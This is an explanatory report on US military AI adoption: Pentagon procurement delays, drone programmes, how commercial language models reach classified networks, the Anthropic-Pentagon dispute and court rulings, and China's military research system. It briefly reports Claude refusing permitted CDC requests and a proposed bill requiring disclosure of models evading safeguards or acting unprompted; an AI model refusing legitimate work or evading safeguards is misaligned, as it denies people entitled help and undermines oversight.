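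The process is also slow. GAO examined 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programmes and found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). The headline is wrong, because 12 years is the total delivery time, not the delay. That pace may suit submarines, but it is longer than the nine years that the basic design of today's large language models has existed.

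To get results faster, the Pentagon has a "middle tier" of programmes that are supposed to finish within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has used this tier more often, but that some programmes entered it with technology that needed longer to develop. The five-year deadline does little good if engineers must spend much of that time making the technology work.

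### How many prototypes get through

There is no reliable transition rate for DARPA. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covered 150 programmes that the agency had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014, but DARPA had defined and recorded transitions so inconsistently that GAO could not calculate a rate. The Pentagon had no standard definition of a transition.

The auditors looked more closely at ten programmes chosen at random. The factors that mattered most were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a subject in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a programme began. Working with likely users and meeting clear technical goals helped later. Ten cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters, but the findings suggest that it is a mistake to wait until after the final test to look for a customer.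 GAO recommended that DARPA review its transition plans regularly, give its managers more training in transition and share more technical data, but the Pentagon declined to make these changes.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) reports that 51% of its completed prototypes had moved to production by the end of fiscal 2023. This figure includes only projects with at least one finished prototype. Of the 450 prototype agreements DIU had signed, 62, or 14%, had led to production awards. That percentage understates DIU's success, because many agreements were unfinished and several companies often competed to meet one need. The production awards have a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion, but buyers may spend far less.

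Older Pentagon programmes often reported transition rates of 55% to 85%, according to Nextgov's *Many Projects in Pentagon’s Emerging Tech Program Still Stuck in Development* (2015). The Rapid Innovation Program funded projects that were closer to use, but one audit found that only 22 of 44 had transitioned, including some whose products found only civilian customers. In 2013, GAO found that most transition programmes it reviewed stopped tracking projects after handing them over, so a product that a unit never used would still have counted as a success.

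### Replicator

In August 2023, the Pentagon began the Replicator initiative to show that it could buy cheap autonomous drones quickly. It planned to deliver "multiple thousands" of drones, for several domains such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblades, small drones that circle and then dive onto a target. They cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

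Replicator had support from the Pentagon's leaders but no budget line of its own. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks expected it to move faster by using the services' existing money instead of building a new bureaucracy. But two officials who worked on the initiative told Steckler that the services insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its explosive. American manufacturers also had limited capacity, and units received the drones without new guidance on how to fight with them.

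Replicator got some contracts signed quickly. DIU asked companies for small uncrewed boats in January 2024 and awarded agreements by August. It is harder to judge whether the chosen systems suited a war in the Pacific, because the DOD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is entirely classified.

The Pentagon moved the Replicator initiative into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025. A second part of the initiative, for shooting down enemy drones, went to a separate task force. The task force made its first purchase, two interceptor systems, in January 2026, according to the small defence site konrad-defense.pages.dev.

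The new group has the budget line that Replicator lacked, but nearly all of its very large 2027 request depends on a reconciliation bill that Congress seems unlikely to pass. In September 2026, Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would build and supply autonomous systems for all the services (Reuters, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The Pentagon hopes to open it by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress (Weeks, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). A permanent command could develop the training and tactics that Replicator neglected, but it would not by itself make American drones cheaper.

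### Eight barriers

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones to explain why military AI spreads slowly. He groups the obstacles into eight kinds:

1. Technical problems. The best object-detection models that can run on a drone's small processor perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. AI guidance has raised the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, but the drones still need human pilots.
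2. Cultural inertia. The Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones in 2014 and continued until 2025, although the drones couldn't keep up and some units left them behind when they deployed. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the idea.
3. Bureaucratic processes. Besides Replicator, Steckler cites an Army history of procurement reform from 1960 to 2009. It found that one study after another had made similar recommendations, with only minor improvements.
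4. Political obstacles. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone and buy something better able to survive jamming. Congressional appropriators have repeatedly stopped it.
5. Industrial challenges. Chinese drones have 90% of the American commercial market. One manufacturer said that avoiding Chinese parts makes drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build in the United States, which sounds exaggerated, but the difference is certainly large.
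6. Testing and evaluation. The Navy's Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter flew a year after the 2012 contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. It decided to retire the aircraft in 2024.
7. Integration. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.
8. Human oversight. Pilots recall waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Finding a target faster does not shorten that wait.

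Most of this evidence comes from individual cases and interviews, some of them anonymous, so it shows that each barrier can cause delay but not how much of the total delay each one causes. One of Steckler's examples shows that the barriers are sometimes low. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for its LUCAS attack drone in summer 2025, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks had copied an Iranian design proven in war, so it had far less research to do.

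Steckler expects a major war to remove many political and bureaucratic obstacles quickly. But a war would not produce batteries and motors that American factories cannot yet make, or give thousands of soldiers instant experience with new equipment.

### Should the Pentagon test less?

Steckler wants to keep testing and oversight but modernize them. In May 2025, the Pentagon ordered its operational testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. He would instead hire specialists to attack AI systems as an enemy might, build more simulators and drone ranges, and set minimum standards for what the services buy. Cheap drones with one simple job may need only a field test by their users, but more complex weapons need closer examination. He argues that soldiers will not use systems they distrust. He also points to the M-16 rifle, which often failed in marines' hands after the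 military rushed it into service in Vietnam.

The opposing argument is that delay is now the greater risk. Ukraine used to take one or two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, but can now do it in as little as two weeks. If a cheap drone fails, Ukrainian soldiers stop using it. A military that spends years perfecting a drone may face an enemy that has already gone through several versions.

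Plumb and Horowitz (2025) make a related argument about AI software in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* They expect the military that adopts AI more successfully to win the competition between the United States and China, and they think the Pentagon keeps experimenting even where it has proven results. They argue that the Pentagon can adopt AI quickly and still use it responsibly, because it already has rules on human oversight and accountability.

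The argument about delay is strong, but it supports changing funding and contracts more than cutting testing. The Navy's underwater drones were delayed for four years after their prototypes were finished. Replicator's main problems were money, selection and production. Steckler thinks its Switchblades were tested too little against jamming. The Fire Scout better supports the case for less testing, although its six years also included further development.

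### What Congress has changed

The defence policy act for 2026 included parts of two bills meant to speed up military buying. The Pentagon has also replaced its program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a group of related products. A single executive could in principle have managed both halves of the Switchblade. The Pentagon has also abolished its main system for approving military requirements, which was notoriously slow. Steckler worries that companies may now find it harder to learn what the military needs. He adds that the F-35 fighter ran years late even though a single office has been in charge of it since 2001.

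Congress proposed more modest reforms this year in the House and Senate versions of the 2027 act, and lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had not used the freedom they had already given it, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee released a negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It has sections on DIU's responsibilities, a faster testing route for selected programmes, and moving low-cost weapons into production. The act would authorize spending, but a separate appropriations act has to provide the money.

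### The AI office and its money

In August 2025, the Pentagon moved the Chief Digital and AI Office under its research chief, whose organization had previously ranked alongside the office. Plumb and Horowitz objected that the military would take the move to mean that AI was still a research project, and that it would add bureaucracy. They cited a project to link information across military command centres, which the office had brought to a first usable version in 18 months and deployed globally six months later. Plumb used to run the office, so she was partly defending her own work. Pentagon officials replied that the change was a step towards "a uniform, AI-first push" and would not add layers of review.

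The move has not obviously left the office short of money or stopped its best-known product. Maven has spread quickly, and funding for the office's shared data and software tools has risen sharply. The objection about the research chief's power looks stronger, because a chief can choose good AI tools and still have no way to make the Army pay for them. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) reports that the chief's office does not receive detailed budget information in time to tell whether the services' technology spending matches the Pentagon's priorities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Pentagon and Services Need to Get on Same Page* reports that the services oppose giving the office more control over their budgets.

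Funding has not consistently matched the administration's AI strategy. In June 2026, the president issued two directives telling national security agencies, among others, to adopt AI faster. Later that month, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for defence. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) points out that the request included no dedicated money for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy".

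Most military commands buy such software with operations and maintenance money, which the war with Iran had depleted. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to these commands and would benefit from the extra money he wants. His complaint is still plausible, because a commander cancelling training flights will struggle to justify a new software licence.

The 2027 request includes more money for AI, with $4.2 billion for computing infrastructure in addition to the money for drones and shared tools. According to Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee, the Senate bill would also change how defence as a whole is funded, by moving nearly $69 billion that the administration requested as one-time money into regular appropriations. If Congress passes the bill, this change would help programmes that need money every year.

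## How commercial AI models enter US military use

American forces now use language models that private companies trained mainly for civilian customers. The Pentagon buys access to a finished model, has the company adapt it, and runs it on military networks. This route skips the research grants, much of the prototype work, and some of the budget cycles that delay a drone or a radar. It also makes the Pentagon dependent on a few companies, some of which have their own views about what their models should do.

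### From contract to daily use

Among commercial models, Anthropic's Claude has the best publicly documented military use, because the company sued the Pentagon in March 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The process starts with a contract, which may be with a company other than the model's developer. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir. Anthropic did not have its own agreement with the Pentagon's AI office until July 2025.

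Both a company and its product need security approval. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a firm support classified projects. In June 2025, officials approved Claude at the highest cloud-security levels for unclassified work, including work with sensitive information that the government does not release. A product needs a higher level of approval to handle Secret information.

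For classified hosting, Anthropic gives a copy of the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and a cloud provider runs it on a closed network. The copy does not change with use. Anthropic cannot see what users type, alter the model or switch it off. It also cannot update the model like ordinary software, so an improved version has to replace the old one completely. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement on prompts that imitate real work before anyone may use it in operations.

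Commercial models must be adapted because they refuse some requests that a government has good reason to make. In 2025 the ordinary version of Claude refused such requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed more than its commercial terms did, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The commercial version also has safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic's remaining limits on military use were therefore contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing.

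The model then has to work with other military software. A chatbot on its own can use only its training data and what a user types or uploads, so it cannot help much with targeting until someone connects it to maps, databases and sensor reports. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes an official who pays for Claude at home and reports doing in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for commercial models, the same official could not build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps) or connect a model to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the Pentagon can lose much of a model's usefulness after buying it.

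Finally, people have to learn to use the model. The AI office has a training task force that has worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). In July 2026 the task force taught sailors of the Pacific Fleet to build agents, so the official's complaint evidently does not apply everywhere.

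### Project Maven from 2017 to the war with Iran

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Contractors took image-recognition methods that universities and technology companies had developed for other purposes and used them to train models on labelled military footage. Analysts were using the first version by the end of that year, which is fast for a Pentagon project.

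Google was one of the contractors on the Pentagon's Project Maven. In spring 2018, several thousand of its employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, which ran out in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Google dropped the rule on weapons in February 2025, and that December its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform.

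Users who say "Maven" today usually mean Palantir's Maven Smart System, which shows image detections on a map together with other intelligence. Staff can use it to propose a target, match it with an available weapon and send it for approval. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. More than 100,000 personnel use the system, according to an official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

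Claude, a language model, was added next. It can search and summarize written intelligence, which image recognition cannot do. For example, it can find the report that explains why a truck marked in a photograph matters. Searching and summarizing such reports had been taking up much of the analysts' time.

The intelligence official whom Steckler cites estimated that staff could process under 100 targets a day at first, 1,000 with Maven and 5,000 with Claude. Counts of targets struck come from other sources. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack, partly thanks to AI. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 by the one-month mark. Another count, whose origin is less clear, is 13,000 targets in 38 days.

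Thirteen thousand targets is about 430 a day over a month, or about 340 a day over 38 days. Both rates are far below 5,000, and below even the 1,000 that the official credited to Maven before Claude. Staff may process many targets that nobody attacks. Still, after the first day, the supply of aircraft and munitions probably limited the campaign more than the speed of producing target lists did. The first day is also a poor test of that speed, because planners usually prepare the opening targets of a war well in advance.

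Throughput also doesn't measure whether the targets were the right ones. If a staff attacks fifty times as many targets and its error rate stays the same, it makes fifty times as many mistakes, and people have less time to catch each one.

Independent evidence on accuracy is limited. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no sign that the software had reduced it. This counts against the claim that Maven has already made war more precise. It does not show that Maven caused the rise, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017 and American forces then attacked far more often. The software has also changed a great deal since then.

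Striking more targets does not necessarily win a war. Nearly nine months after the first strikes on Iran, Iranian forces were still attacking American positions in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials said the AI systems had largely done what their makers designed them to do.

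### The agreements of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and xAI (which makes Grok and has since been bought by SpaceX). Each was worth up to $200 million over two years. The agreements were formally for prototypes, although the companies had already built the models.

Official announcements gave few details of the agreements. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes them. The companies agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Under all four agreements, the company and the Pentagon also exchange information in both directions,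 which means that the companies' engineers help to work out what the military does with their models. The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an amended version of OpenAI's agreement asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final agreement does not include it. The Pentagon also denies that the two sides agreed to the clause. However, The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

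Whichever account is right, the Pentagon wanted the clause, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it. The request is understandable, because a model that refuses to discuss explosives is little use to a bomb-disposal team. But refusals are also a safeguard, and a general instruction to minimize them could remove useful ones along with the annoying ones.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that made commercial models central to the Pentagon's plans. It lists seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, and sets a goal of making the newest models available within 30 days of their public release. In a passage that dismisses "utopian idealism" about responsible AI, Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which would leave suppliers with no say over uses that the law allows.

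The 30-day goal was ambitious. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it joined GenAI.mil at the end of August, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Updating a model on a system that has already passed its checks should be faster than adding a supplier, but the Pentagon still has to test each replacement.

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The agreements did not include Anthropic.

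### GenAI.mil and its users

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, opened in December 2025 for unclassified work. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). About 3 million military and civilian staff have access, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

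Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. The site had 80,000 users at its launch and 1.5 million by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). More than 2 million people used it in one week in September, which would be about two-thirds of everyone with access (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The Pentagon counts about half a million users as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

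Usage has grown, but the earlier figures are hard to compare. Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily" users. A few weeks later, Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million users without calling them daily, so the June figure may have been everyone who had ever used the site. A count of users also includes people who have little choice about using AI. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work to the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The rule may well teach a useful skill, but it would raise the number of users even if the model did not improve the work.

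GenAI.mil has nevertheless spread faster than almost any other technology in this account. Staff already had computers, many knew the products from home, and no unit had to reorganize to start using a chatbot. Horowitz's theory predicts quick adoption in such a case. It would predict much slower adoption of AI agents that take over part of a headquarters' work, because officers would have to change who does what.

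### How the dispute with Anthropic began

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two had always been in its terms for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work with both in place.

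Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers if it disagreed.

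Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since using the Act would imply that the department needed a supplier it was also prepared to call a risk.

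Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that current AI could not handle some uses safely. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The war with Iran began a day later, while Claude was still on military networks.

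Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He wrote that the risk had grown as the company insisted on limits beyond those set by law, asked for an approval role in operations, became hostile in the press and questioned a use of its model during active operations. Michael later explained that "approval role" referred to a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its restrictions. The questioning was a remark by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Before the Pentagon took action, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to that use.

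Negotiations had not quite ended on 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal notice of its designation the same day.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law at issue there defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings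 are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to keep future models sound.

Lin also pointed out that in April, White House officials had discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with advanced hacking skills, and that the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it. Lin saw this as inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government could reply that using a model to find software flaws is safer than using it inside a targeting system, but it submitted no evidence to explain the difference.

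The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its information systems was a security risk, according to a small news site's summary of the opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On free speech, the majority attributed the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, not its public statements, according to Reason's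 *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin had concluded the opposite from much the same events.

Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws and orders. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, but the California judgment rejects the much broader attempt to make every contractor cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because since 2018 the court has overturned three major rulings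 that favoured the executive.

The Pentagon has nearly finished replacing Claude. In March its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to do so, which ran out on 1 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched "months ago", and Michael told Vincent that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the move shows that the Pentagon can replace a model deep inside its software in roughly half a year, even during a war. Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute.

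### May a supplier limit what the military does?

Anthropic argues that a supplier may refuse to let customers use its product for things the product cannot do safely. The company trains and tests the model, so it knows more than a commander does about how the model fails. It also argues that lawfulness is too weak a standard when the law is older than the technology. This second argument has some force. The Pentagon's main rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons, for instance, is a directive that its own leaders can rewrite, so a standard of "any lawful use" lets the customer set part of the limit.

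The Pentagon holds that only the law and the government may set limits, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the practical argument that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Officers may disagree about whether a search counts as mass surveillance, and they can hardly consult the company during an operation. The difficulty grows if several models with different terms run inside the same software. Thayer, who also filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

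Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its suppliers, so neither side disputes that a company can refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms or that the Pentagon can then buy elsewhere. They disagree about what else the government may do to a company that refuses. Google lost one contract when it left Maven in 2018, whereas Anthropic faced a ban across the government and a boycott by every military contractor. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a supply chain risk.

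The Pentagon has the better case on the narrower question of whether it can refuse contract terms it cannot work with. The case for treating a disagreement over terms as a threat of sabotage is much weaker, especially when the model is a fixed copy that its maker cannot access. The Pentagon has to trust whoever trains the next version, because tests may miss a hidden flaw, but it has to trust all its suppliers in the same way.

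The effect of a supplier's limits depends on the competition. Anthropic had leverage early in 2026 because classified systems relied on Claude. Eight other companies are now on those networks for lawful operational use, so a refusal by one company hurts that company a lot but has little effect on the military. Such limits would bind the Pentagon only if most leading developers insisted on them or Congress wrote them into law.

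In October 2026, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would have the Pentagon collect more information from companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. According to Vincent, these companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights (the trained parameters), past security incidents, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours and significant flaws within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still correct. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the rules.

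Such reports would give the Pentagon better evidence than the tone of a negotiation for judging whether to trust a supplier. The supplier and the public would not learn from them how the Pentagon uses the model.

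## How China's state research system serves its military

Chinese universities are much less able to refuse military demands than Anthropic, which could reject the Pentagon's terms and sue. Nearly all the important ones belong to the state, and a ministry or province funds them and has a say in who runs them. Outsiders can document this funding and supervision fairly well, but they know much less about what happens to any particular research result.

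### Where the money comes from

Chinese professors usually apply for basic research funding from the National Natural Science Foundation, which chooses projects by expert review. The National Key R&D Programs fund larger projects with set goals, often run by teams from several institutions. Neither is a military programme. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees the foundation, according to *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025). Since 2023 the ministry has also been the permanent office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that sets national research priorities and is responsible for coordinating military and civilian science. The ministry therefore has an official reason to consider military needs when it plans civilian research, but this does not show that it chooses individual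 grants to benefit the military.

The military and the arms industry also fund research themselves. The PLA's Equipment Development Department pays for early work on future weapons, partly through a joint fund with the Ministry of Education for university researchers. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), a civilian agency that manages the arms industry, supports dozens of universities. The defence conglomerates jointly supervise and fund at least nine universities, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site.

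Provinces help pay for local universities and laboratories. By mid-2024, more than ten had set up their own science and technology commissions, many led jointly by the provincial party secretary and the governor. Companies registered as military suppliers can also receive government subsidies, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). China publishes no total for military AI research, so nobody outside the government can say which of these sources matters most.

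### How a civilian project acquires a military user

Suppose a professor uses a foundation grant to work out how a group of drones can share its tasks when some drop out. The professor publishes the method, and a student writes the software. The PLA or a conglomerate's research institute may then pay the laboratory to adapt the method to a military drone, or the institute may hire the student. The original grant needs no military purpose, and American research with civilian funding can reach the Pentagon in much the same way.

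If the adapted version is secret, the university needs a credential for confidential weapons research. More than 150 universities had one by 2017, according to the national security website War on the Rocks, citing a Chinese journal on secrecy. They are a minority of the well over a thousand Chinese universities that award bachelor's degrees, but they include many of the strongest in engineering. They may never publish the secret part of their work.

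In some cases a military partner is involved in the research from the start. Since the early 2000s, the National Natural Science Foundation has run a joint fund, known as NSAF, with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. University researchers apply to the fund for money to do basic research on subjects that interest both institutions. The weapons programme also recruits directly. According to ThePrint, in 2013 it sponsored 40 doctoral students at Tsinghua University, who had to work for it after graduating.

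Some analysts believe, as Gupta and colleagues reported, that PLA money also passes through ordinary civilian programmes. Chinese papers usually list the grants that funded them, so an analyst can connect a civilian grant to a paper and then look for a military contract with the same laboratory. A match is good evidence that the laboratory works for both civilian and military customers, but weak evidence that the grant paid for the military work, because a large institute may have hundreds of unrelated projects.

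### Who does the research

Research at the PLA's own universities, such as the National University of Defense Technology, has the shortest route to military use because the researchers already belong to the PLA. In autumn 2026, the PLA's engineering university for ground forces opened a college for uncrewed and intelligent systems and two colleges for sergeants in support roles, according to InternetUA's *Китай створив військові коледжі для ШІ та безпілотників* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a South China Morning Post report. If organizational change is the main limit on adoption, as Horowitz's theory suggests, training these sergeants may help the PLA adopt AI as much as another laboratory would.

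The seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence are harder to classify. They teach civilians and publish widely, but they report to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology instead of the Ministry of Education. The industry ministry also oversees SASTIND. Murphy (2024) identifies three means of control in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*: money, appointments and supervision. The universities are among 70 organizations on the industry ministry's budget. The ministry's party committee confirmed two vice presidents of the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics after a probationary period, and ministry officials attend important meetings at the other universities. Murphy assumes that the ministry's funding is substantial but gives no figure, and finds it unclear what support SASTIND adds.

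This arrangement is much older than military-civil fusion. China copied it from the Soviet Union, where many ministries had their own universities. A defence-technology commission took charge of the original seven in 1961. Two universities have since left the group and two others have joined. In 1999 the government ended most ministries' control of universities, but it left control of the Seven Sons unchanged. Their graduates still join defence contractors in disproportionate numbers.

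The Chinese Academy of Sciences serves the military through its individual institutes. Its Institute of Automation works on computer vision and robots and holds patents on drone groups and air combat algorithms. The institute has also won PLA contracts, including one for AI that distinguishes between magnetic signals. McFaul and colleagues think this AI was probably for advanced sensors. Armed forces use magnetic signals to find submarines, among other things. The academy is also the most frequent outside research partner of nearly all the Seven Sons, according to Murphy's count of English-language papers from 2012 to 2022.

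China Electronics Technology Group, one of the conglomerates, has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. Because laboratories and factories have the same owner, a project avoids one of the handovers at which American prototypes stall. But the PLA still has to want the product, and an institute with a guaranteed place in the group may have little incentive to find out what soldiers need.

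The government also designates certain laboratories as "defence science and technology key laboratories". The network dates from 1991, according to *China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025), published by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. The label does not reliably show which laboratories do military work. CRSI (2026), an American research-security group, warns that separating these laboratories from others that support defence research may be "a semantic exercise", since many of the others also run classified programmes or work with the PLA.

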